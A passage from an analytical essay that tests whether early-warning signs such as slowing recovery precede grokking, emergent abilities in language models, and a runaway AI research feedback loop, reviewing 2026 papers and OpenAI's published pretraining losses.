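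Networks trained on the four learnable operations without weight decay showed a comparable rise and did not generalise either. The later paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay on SCAN and Dyck, but this zero is the number of runs that grokked, whereas a false positive would be an alarm in one of those runs.

Across the two papers, nearly every network that grokked had shown the signal, but so had networks that never grokked. The first finding alone could lead readers to commit the prosecutor's fallacy and assume that a network showing the signal will probably grok. Xu concludes that local measurements of curvature can show that the error surface is reorganising but may not be enough to predict the outcome.

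Another measure in the companion paper separated the groups better. It tracks the gap between the second and third strongest directions in the network's recent weight changes. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay and in only one of the 12 without it, and that network eventually grokked, very late. But because the two groups differ in weight decay, the measure may be detecting the weight decay. The test also leaves out the two operations that networks failed to learn even with weight decay, which would have been a harder test.

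Some precursors appear on one small task but not on another. On modular arithmetic and Dyck, the network's path through weight space became less concentrated in one direction before grokking, but on SCAN it kept becoming more concentrated before, during and after grokking.

### Escape by noise

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that before grokking, a network is stuck in a poor but stable state until random variation between batches pushes it out, which would make grokking a noise-induced transition.

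They studied networks with only 170 parameters and no nonlinear parts, so that they could calculate the stable states exactly. Training penalises large weights with strength β, which has much the same effect as weight decay. If a feature of the data has true strength a, and a three-layer network represents it with strength λ, the states in which the network uses the feature satisfy

λ − a + β/λ^(1/3) = 0

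Below a critical β, this equation has one stable and one unstable solution, which merge in a fold at the critical value. For a = 0.8, the formula gives a fold at β = 0.35, and Ersoy and Wiesner found it at 0.36.

However, the state in which the network has learned the feature is the one that disappears at this fold. If an experimenter slowly raised β, recovery should slow before the network forgot the feature. The unlearned state, λ = 0, stays stable on both sides of the fold. A network trapped there at a fixed β is not approaching a tipping point, so this account predicts no slowing before it learns.

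Networks that started in a trap took about 5,500 passes through the data to escape, compared with about ten for networks with random starting weights. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as the theory of escape over a barrier predicts. The slope implied a barrier about 50 times higher than the calculated one. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the excess to the network's many other directions. But in the formula they use, those directions multiply the escape time by a constant, which does not change the slope, so the excess remains unexplained. An error in the estimated noise strength could be the cause.

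These experiments show that traps can produce delays that look like grokking, but the researchers themselves put the networks in the traps. The researchers suggest testing the theory by varying the learning rate in standard grokking tasks, and Xu's companion paper contains such a test. Grokking took about 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, about 2,700 at 0.001 and about 136,000 at 0.00003. The number of steps was close to inversely proportional to the learning rate, as if the networks were drifting steadily towards the solution. A law for escape from a trap, fitted to the two higher rates, would predict more than 10⁴⁰ steps at the lowest.

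This counts against noise as the main cause of grokking in modular arithmetic. It is not decisive, because Xu's training method rescales the gradients, so the noise may depend on the learning rate differently.

### Collapse of spectral entropy

Truong and colleagues look at the network's internal activity just before its output. They measure how much this activity varies from example to example in each of d directions, and convert the amounts into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one. The *normalised spectral entropy* is

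−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log d

The normalized entropy is one if the variation is spread evenly over all directions and zero if it lies in a single direction. In the paper's networks, with d = 128, it fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to about 0.61 when they grokked, which is equivalent to going from about 44 equally active directions to about 19.

Truong and colleagues report that the entropy fell below 0.609 before grokking in all ten runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In three of five replication runs, the entropy was still above 0.609 when the network grokked. The 1,020-step lead comes from a different criterion, a fall in entropy of more than 0.05 within five readings. On a task of combining permutations, that criterion gave a warning in only five of ten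 runs.

They also found a clear false alarm in a simpler type of network that lacked a transformer's attention mechanism. The network memorised its sums and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it had still not generalised after 80,000 steps.

An intervention gives the entropy account some support. The researchers blended each example's internal activity with 10% of another's, which kept the entropy from falling as usual and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. They acknowledge that the blending may also have disrupted training in other ways.

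Truong and colleagues connect their work to critical slowing down through a forecasting formula, in which the time left before grokking is proportional to the entropy's distance from the threshold raised to the power 1.65. The formula gives about 5,500 steps at a distance of 0.1 and about 1,700 at 0.05, so the entropy falls faster as grokking approaches. Critical slowing down, however, concerns how long a disturbance lasts, not how fast a trend accelerates. Individual forecasts also have a margin of about 6,000 steps either way, in runs that last about 14,000.

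### A change of dimension

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) adapts a model of earthquakes to neural networks by assigning each component of a network's gradient to a point on a random graph. Components above a threshold, set at the largest 10%, pass part of their value to their neighbours. This may push the neighbours over the threshold too, and Wang measures the size of the resulting cascade. Across networks with different numbers of parameters N, the largest cascade grows as a power of N. Wang calls the exponent the effective dimension, which is one for purely random gradients.

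In modular addition, the dimension fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports that it rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in XOR, a logic task with four possible inputs. These changes run in opposite directions, although the paper cites the modular addition results as showing an identical pattern. Anyone using the measure on a new task would therefore not know whether to watch for a rise or a fall. XOR also has no separate test examples, so the jump there is sudden learning and not grokking in the usual sense.

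In contrast to Xu's companion paper, Wang reports that runs that would grok could be told apart from those that wouldn't 100 to 200 passes through the data before grokking. At pass 100, the dimension was about 1.02 in the group that grokked and 1.75 in the group that did not. But the two groups contained different mixes of network sizes, and the dimension is calculated from differences between sizes. Across all sizes tested, grokking times ranged from 29 to 3,000 passes, so some networks may already have grokked by pass 100. The measure also describes a whole family of networks and can't be computed for one run in progress.

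### What each account implies about slowing

| Account | What happens at the jump | Should recovery slow first? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | The network leaves a narrow path through weight space | Unclear, because growing curvature can mean faster recovery or an instability | Effect of swapping two training steps |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Noise carries the network over a barrier | No, while training conditions stay fixed | Escape times |
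| Truong and colleagues | Internal activity concentrates in fewer directions | Yes, if a stable state is lost | Spread of internal activity |
| Wang | Gradient cascades pass through a critical point | Yes, near a critical point | Cascade sizes |

None of these papers reports a recovery rate, so none tests critical slowing down in the sense used for lakes. Slowing comes from a flatter valley, while Xu's signal, the commutator defect, usually means that the surface has become more curved. The defect might still be a useful precursor, but it would be specific to neural networks, just as the unusually fast repairs were specific to the Reddit game.

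Recovery would be easier to measure in a neural network than in any ecosystem. A researcher could save a network during training, make two copies, change one slightly, and train both on the same batches in the same order. Batch noise would affect both copies almost equally, so the distance between them would show how quickly the changed copy recovers. Repeating this at many points in training would show whether recovery slows before grokking, and whether it also slows in networks that never grok. Xu already perturbs networks during training but reports only when grokking occurs.

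A random push could easily miss the direction that is losing stability, because in a network with 290,000 parameters, typically only about 0.2% of the push's length lies along any one direction.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Language models also seem to gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. Sceptics, notably Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, argued that many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored. If a test counts a 40-digit answer only when every digit is right, a model that gets 90% of digits right scores about 1.5%, and one that gets 99% right scores about 67%. Steady improvement in accuracy per digit therefore appears as a sudden jump in the score.

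Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer another explanation, based on differences between random seeds. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that solved most of the problems and one that solved almost none. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network at each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seed.

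The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring does not explain them. No network succeeded below a minimum size of three layers or two attention heads per layer. A cluster of successful networks appeared abruptly just above that minimum, though most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes.

Results for real language models were similar. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random weights. They then continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them reached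 about 25% or better. Guessing scores 25%, so the sudden gain came mostly from learning to give a valid answer, not from knowledge of the subjects.

Across the same 80 seeds, the distribution of ordinary training error had a single, smooth peak, so someone tracking only that error would not have known that the models differed in what they could do.

These results suggest a way to forecast some abilities. If 5% of small models succeed at a task, a developer would need to train 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Rare early successes would show that the ability is within reach of slightly larger models. Zhao and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, who found that training a model directly on a task can bring out an ability at a smaller size than usual. Both methods require the developer to know which ability to look for.

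### Two peaks without flickering

Networks trained from different seeds produce a distribution with two peaks, as a flickering lake does. The variance across seeds rises as more networks succeed and falls once most do, and the lake's variance follows the same course.

But flickering happens in one system over time, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared separate networks at the end of training, each in one cluster or the other. Likewise, finding that some of 200 similar lakes are clear and others turbid would suggest that the same conditions allow two outcomes, but not that any lake is switching between them or losing stability. Model size also doesn't change gradually for a single network, since each larger network is trained from scratch. And when the results form two clusters, the variance across seeds mostly reflects how many networks succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate a recovery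 rate.

The closest thing to flickering over time in these studies comes from Xu's Dyck runs at the highest learning rate, where test accuracy crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times in each run. One network first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above it for three consecutive readings until step 11,900. These crossings don't establish flickering, which requires accuracy to move between two distinct levels, because many of them could be small wobbles around 98%.

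Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual models over time in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of open language models with saved copies from throughout training, and examined ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Their tests included repeating a sequence and working out which person a sentence refers to. Abilities appeared abruptly and at different times in different seeds, and larger models gained them earlier on average. Once a model began to answer correctly, it did not go back to a wrong answer, so the models showed no flickering.

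Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a transformer uses. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, a model has to use what followed the last time. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads from just after a jump and inserted them into a copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the obstacle was learning which words to attend to.

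The patterns do not provide a warning, because they appeared in the same interval as the ability. For most of training, the saved copies of the model were 1,000 steps apart, too far to show what happened just before the jump. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern. If so, the jump may be more like a chance discovery than a loss of stability, and there would be no reason to expect critical slowing down before it.

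### From small models to frontier models

The evidence on precursors of grokking, including Xu's tests of the commutator defect, comes from networks with at most about 1.5 million parameters. GPT-4 probably has roughly a million times as many. The training conditions differ as well. Xu chose strong weight decay so that grokking would happen in a reasonable time, and the networks trained repeatedly on a few thousand examples or fewer. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found grokking-like behaviour in the pretraining of large language models, but did not look for the entropy signal there.

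Taking five measurements of the defect every 500 steps would require 20 gradient calculations each time, adding only about 4% to the computation if the batches were as large as in training. Setting the threshold for an alarm is harder, because it would have to be based on comparable runs that did and did not make the jump, and a developer can't train dozens of frontier models to get that data.

The evidence that chance differences between seeds carry over is stronger, though incomplete. Two independent studies found them in real language models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded with every seed on the mixture where the smaller one had succeeded with only some. When exam questions were rarer, the larger model also succeeded with only some seeds. A larger model may therefore learn common skills reliably while still depending on chance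 for rarer ones. These models were not fully independent, since they shared most of their starting weights, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

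## Whether the AI research feedback loop has a tipping point that slows recovery

Worldwide AI research can't be repeated the way the training of a small network can, so we have to rely more on theory. In the equation that most models of the AI research feedback loop share, growth can come close to running away and still recover from disturbances as quickly as before.

### The growth equation

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

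g = (1/A)·dA/dt = c·A^(−b)·E^q

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and g is its growth rate. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent q measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time, and is below one if additional researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = q/b is the *returns to software research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

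To include the feedback loop, let

E = A^s·H

where H stands for people and computing power and grows at a rate n. The number s is the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI does not help with research, s is zero. Epoch AI considers the case s = 1, in which AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

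The rest of this calculation is original and does not appear in Epoch AI's post, although two papers from 2026 contain parts of it. It assumes that s changes slowly. Effort then grows at the rate sg + n, and the research law gives

(dg/dt)/g = qn − (b − qs)g

The first term is the speedup from more people and computing power. The second is the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find, which the feedback loop partly offsets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same balance without splitting effort into AI's contribution and everything else.

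Growth is steady when the two terms are equal, at

g* = qn/(b − qs) = rn/(1 − rs)

The feedback loop therefore multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − rs), which goes to infinity as rs approaches one. Above one, no steady growth rate exists, and growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it.

### Runaway without slowing

The recovery rate comes from the slope of dg/dt at the steady value g*, as it did for the lake. Since dg/dt = qn·g − (b − qs)g², the slope at g* is qn − 2qn = −qn. Small deviations therefore shrink at the rate qn, which does not depend on s. Stronger feedback (a larger s) weakens the drag but also raises the growth rate it acts on, and the two effects cancel exactly.

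At a fold, the stable state meets an unstable one. In this equation, the only other steady state is zero growth, and the stable state moves away from it towards infinity. Growth still returns to the stable state at the same rate after a small disturbance.

Suppose b = 0.5, q = 0.6 and n = 0.5 a year. Then r is 1.2, and the threshold is s = 0.83.

| Feedback s | Steady growth per year | Doubling time of efficiency | Recovery rate | Yearly autocorrelation | Variance of g, compared with no feedback |
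|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 14 months | 0.3 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 months | 0.3 | 0.74 | 6.25 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 weeks | 0.3 | 0.74 | 100 |

At s = 0.75, the loop is nine-tenths of the way to the threshold and efficiency grows about 400-fold a year, yet neither of the standard signs of slowing has changed. The last two columns are calculated for random shocks of constant strength w to the logarithm of g, so a typical shock changes growth by a fixed percentage. The variance of log g is then w²/(2qn), which does not depend on s. The variance of g itself rises with g² because the same percentage of a larger number is larger. Researchers also found rising variance without rising autocorrelation before stock market crashes.

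The standard signals can also suggest an approaching tipping point when rs has not changed. If investment weakened and n fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the recovery rate would halve, the yearly autocorrelation would rise to 0.86 and the variance of log g would double. Growth would meanwhile be falling towards half its former rate. An investment boom would have the opposite effect, making growth look more stable on these measures as it sped up.

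### Growth lags behind its steady value

Actual growth would lag behind the values in the table. With a recovery rate of 0.3, half of any small gap between the two remains after 2.3 years. If s jumped from 0.5 to 0.75, steady growth would rise from 1.5 to 6 a year, but actual growth would reach only 1.9 after one year and 3.6 after five.

This lag explains an apparent conflict with the other paper. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number, which corresponds to rs, that compares the extra progress generated by each gain in capability with the extra difficulty of the next one. Burtsev finds that, without delays, a small disturbance to capability while AI is improving at speed v dies away at a rate equivalent to v(b − qs). That rate does fall to zero when rs reaches one.

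Both results are right. If growth keeps up with its steady value, v is qn/(b − qs) and Burtsev's rate equals qn. If growth lags, v is too small to offset the weakening drag, and recovery slows. Near the threshold, growth always lags because its steady value rises without limit. The next table uses the same settings, except that s starts at zero and rises by 0.1 a year.

| Feedback s | Steady growth per year | Growth actually reached | Recovery rate |
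|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.83 | no limit | 1.6 | 0 |

So some slowing would appear in practice, but the signal would be weaker if s rose more gradually, whereas in a lake more gradual change makes the signal clearer. If s rose by only 0.01 a year, the recovery rate at s = 0.75 would still be 0.21, because growth would have had more time to catch up.

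Measuring the recovery rate would be useful because the rate reaches zero at the threshold for any q and n. But by the rule given earlier, estimating a rate of 0.3 a year to within 25% takes more than 100 years of data collected under roughly constant conditions. Modern AI research has existed for a fraction of that time, and its conditions have never been constant.

### What to watch instead

The growth equation offers a more practical indicator, the acceleration (dg/dt)/g, which is the percentage rate at which growth itself is growing. Acceleration is less than qn when rs is below one, because the drag is positive, and greater than qn when rs is above one, because the drag is negative. This holds whether or not growth has caught up with its steady value, so acceleration above qn is a sign that the loop has passed the threshold.

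In the example with s rising by 0.1 a year, this happens after 8.3 years, when growth is 1.6 a year. The solution reaches infinity 3.2 years later. The alarm comes too late to warn of the threshold, but before most of the acceleration. An analyst who wants more notice can compute (qn − acceleration)/g, which equals b − qs, and check whether it is falling towards zero.

Inputs to AI research have been growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough figure of a tripling every year for both staff and experimental computing power, which makes n about 1.1. With q = 0.6, growth would have to nearly double every year before it exceeded what the extra inputs could explain. The acceleration would also have to last, because a one-off increase of 50% in H raises g by 28% immediately, with no change in s. gw suggested that a backlog of research and computing power caused the sudden bend in OpenAI's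 pretraining loss, and such a backlog would be a one-off increase of this kind.

The test is simpler if H stays constant, because n is then zero and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(b − qs) times as long as the last. Doubling times lengthen below the threshold and shorten above it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. One system needs two papers to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The returns r are 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

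AI capability can stay finite even if its doubling time keeps shortening. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that capability reaches infinity on some date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build and squares the efficiency of the one before, starting from two. The doubling time halves with every generation, but efficiency after a year is still finite, at 65,536. Because training runs can take three months or more, Ord expects that finite but faster-than-exponential growth is much more likely than growth to infinity.

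Delay also makes the threshold harder to detect. In Burtsev's model, a loop that has only just passed the threshold amplifies disturbances so slowly at first that the result looks like ordinary acceleration. However fast research becomes, a disturbance's growth rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a disturbance takes at least 1.9 years to double.

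Measurements at one company could miss the threshold. Burtsev shows that organisations that learn from each other can pass it together even if none would alone. If two equal companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

### What would bring back a fold

The loop can have a fold only if two different growth rates are stable under the same underlying conditions. If s is constant, there is at most one stable rate, because the drag is a straight line and crosses the constant push only once. A fold would therefore require the growth of people and computing power to depend on g.

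Money could create such a link. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. They do not discuss folds, but a small extension of their loop can produce one. Suppose investors add little while progress is slow, rush in when it speeds up, and eventually run into limits on chip factories and electricity. Input growth is then n = n₀ + m·f(g), where f is the same S-shaped function as in the lake model, and the growth equation becomes

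(dg/dt)/g = qn₀ + qm·f(g) − (b − qs)g

The right-hand side has the same form as the lake's a − bx + r·f(x). Suppose s = 0.5 and investors add up to 0.5 a year to input growth. They add half of that when g is 1.5, and the steepness is 8, as for the lake. As n₀ slowly rises from zero, growth climbs to about 1.15 a year. When n₀ passes 0.33, it jumps to about 2.5, and it falls back only if n₀ drops to about 0.2.

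Critical slowing down returns with the fold, but only late in the approach to it. The recovery rate first rises from 0.09 at n₀ = 0.15 to 0.14 at n₀ = 0.25. It is still 0.13 at n₀ = 0.30, then drops to zero at n₀ = 0.33. Growth would seem to be getting more stable for most of the approach, and recovery would always take at least seven years.

Such a fold requires a response that is steep in the middle and then levels off. With these settings, an increase of 0.1 in g has to raise annual input growth by more than 0.033 at some point. If the response stayed that steep at every growth rate, it would act like a larger s and produce runaway growth with no second stable state. Nobody has measured how investment responds to the pace of AI progress in enough detail to know which shape is more accurate.

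Politics could have the opposite effect. Forethought suggests that people might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID restrictions. Input growth would then fall as g rose, which would make recovery faster and a fold less likely.

A rise and fall in s does not create a fold either. Burtsev's model assumes that AI's contributions pass more fully into the next generation as capability rises, while further progress gets harder. The reproduction number can therefore climb above one and later drop below it. In one scenario it exceeds one only modestly and falls back well before AI reaches broad human-level competence, yet this brings human-level competence forward from 24 years away to 13. The dates depend on made-up settings, but the pattern is plausible. The burst is temporary because capability keeps changing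 and never settles into a second steady growth rate.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason for such bursts. If training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI speeds up research on only one of them, even cutting that part's computing use to zero would at most double overall efficiency. The feedback therefore weakens as that part's computing use shrinks.

### Estimates of r

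How close AI research is to runaway growth depends on both r and s, and most of the evidence concerns r. If effort rises in proportion to efficiency after full automation, s = 1 and the threshold is r = 1.

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from each improvement and record how many tests they run. For four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of researchers who had published on the subject. All four central estimates of r were above one, but each rests on effectively a single data point, so Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight. For comparison, r for the whole United States economy is about 0.3.

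Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the first stage of training. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. The final estimate is close to the threshold only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, and Forethought calls several of them speculative.

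*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) draws on estimates for three subfields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. Efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Both returns have to exceed one, so the outcome depends on the lower of the two.

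| Source | What the estimate covers | Central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Forethought | AI software after full automation, with computing power fixed | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chan and colleagues | Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | Intervals between 0.4 and 3.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Frontier language models | About 1 | None given |
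| Tadepalli | Efficiency alone | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Tadepalli | Capability alone | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli drew random values for all the uncertain quantities and found a runaway in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them. A runaway occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The speed of a runaway depends on q and b separately, so even a precise value of r would not determine it. Chan and colleagues use averages of q = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With those values, each doubling after full automation takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A q above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Tadepalli and many other modellers assume that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.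 With the same r but Forethought's q of 0.6, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold rise would take about three years. In Forethought's own central case, which includes a penalty for scarce computing power, each doubling initially takes 97% as long as the last.

The alarm level also depends on q. With inputs tripling every year, growth has to nearly double annually to pass the test if q is 0.6, and more than quadruple if q is 1.4.

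Much of the speed-up that Forethought predicts would come directly from automation rather than from the runaway feedback loop. In its central case, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster, and the feedback loop then speeds it up or slows it down from there. This initial jump is a sudden increase in research effort, so the growth rate need not recover more slowly from disturbances beforehand.

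### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips are scarce, a larger AI workforce adds less to research effort, which lowers s. In a common model, effort is proportional to labour to the power α times computing power to the power 1 − α. In that model, s equals α after full automation if the number of chips is fixed. For a company that spends its money efficiently, α is also labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If α is a third, r would have to exceed 3 for a runaway. Forethought's figure of 1.2 already includes this limit, with α set to a half, so it is an estimate of rs and isn't directly comparable with the others.

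That model allows labour to replace computing power to a moderate degree. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the actual degree in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. In their alternative model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, they estimate almost no substitution, and extra AI researchers achieve little without more chips. Both estimates rely on the same limited data, so the conclusion depends on whether progress requires experiments close to the scale of the largest models.

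Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that this does not help in the alternative model, where better algorithms make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same. Forethought also argues that this number has not risen in recent years, because companies bought more chips but also trained larger models, and that software kept improving anyway. Past estimates of r would then already reflect a shortage of full-scale experiments.

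The second argument is the better one, but it assumes that software progress depended little on growth in scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might learn to do so more reliably, but small experiments can also be a poor guide to what works in the largest models. Tadepalli's 49% figure does not account for this dispute, because the model behind it counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run their experiments.

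### Weak data behind the estimates

The data for both sides of the ratio have problems. Many estimates measure research effort by counting authors in a field. A narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed, and a broad one includes people whose work had no effect. Either error biases the result if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

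On the output side, software progress and computing power grew together for years, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of the best-known advances, including the transformer, help far more at large scale than at small. Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates from this period are probably too high for a world where computing power stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which biases them downwards. They also mostly measure how efficiently developers can train AI, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it.

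The law comes from economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it where research effort grows manyfold within a year or two. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. This is valid only while growth is steady, so the method would fail just as the loop began to run away.

The value of r depends most on which efficiency estimate is used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives r = 1. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining at small scale, to ten times a year, for all software improvements together. If effort still triples, r would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

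Cunningham and colleagues also offer one of the few estimates of s. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out at about 9% a point. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

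A value of 9% per point corresponds to an s of about 0.56. If r = 1, rs is also 0.56, and the feedback loop would raise steady growth to 2.3 times its level without the loop. The lowest efficiency estimate gives an rs of only 0.2, while the highest gives nearly 1.2, which is past the threshold of 1.

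## What the measured record of AI progress shows

The estimates of r and s are consistent with a research loop anywhere from far below its threshold to slightly past it. Measurements of AI capability could narrow this range, because a strengthening loop should make progress accelerate. Three public data series show acceleration, though at different dates.

| Series | What it measures | Size | When progress sped up |
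|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | How badly models predict unseen code after pretraining | 13 models since 2022, about one every four months | February 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Combined score on many benchmarks | Record-setting releases since March 2022, unevenly spaced | 2024, and late 2025 for Anthropic alone |
| METR's time horizons | Length of software task that a model completes half the time | 26 models, 228 tasks | 2024 |

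Each point is a separate model, so the spacing depends on when companies finish or release one.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The sharpest acceleration is in the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. The company tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a common measure on which developers could base shared safety standards, and accepts that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands.

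As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers calculate the loss by first taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all tokens.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham excluded an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.08 in the three and a half years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. A fall of 0.12 means that the model gives the correct token about an eighth more probability on average. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates that the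 slope became four to ten times as steep, depending on how one fits the trend.

A straight line fits the years before the break poorly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model that came out between them, did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Sustained improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

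Some of this shape may come from the measurement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide text into tokens differently from later models, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the newer method divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.50 becomes 0.53 even though the model is no worse at predicting the code. That increase is equivalent to more than a year of progress at the old rate. Such an error would make the early years look flatter than they were, but it could not cause a bend in 2026, long after the switch.

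Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. This objection could apply to the bend itself. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight models, whose settings anyone can download, and found that losses on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly across them. That weakens the objection, but a single company could still have bent its own curve by putting much more code into its training data in 2026.

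OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The chart plots loss against date, so it does not separate the effect of better training methods from that of larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

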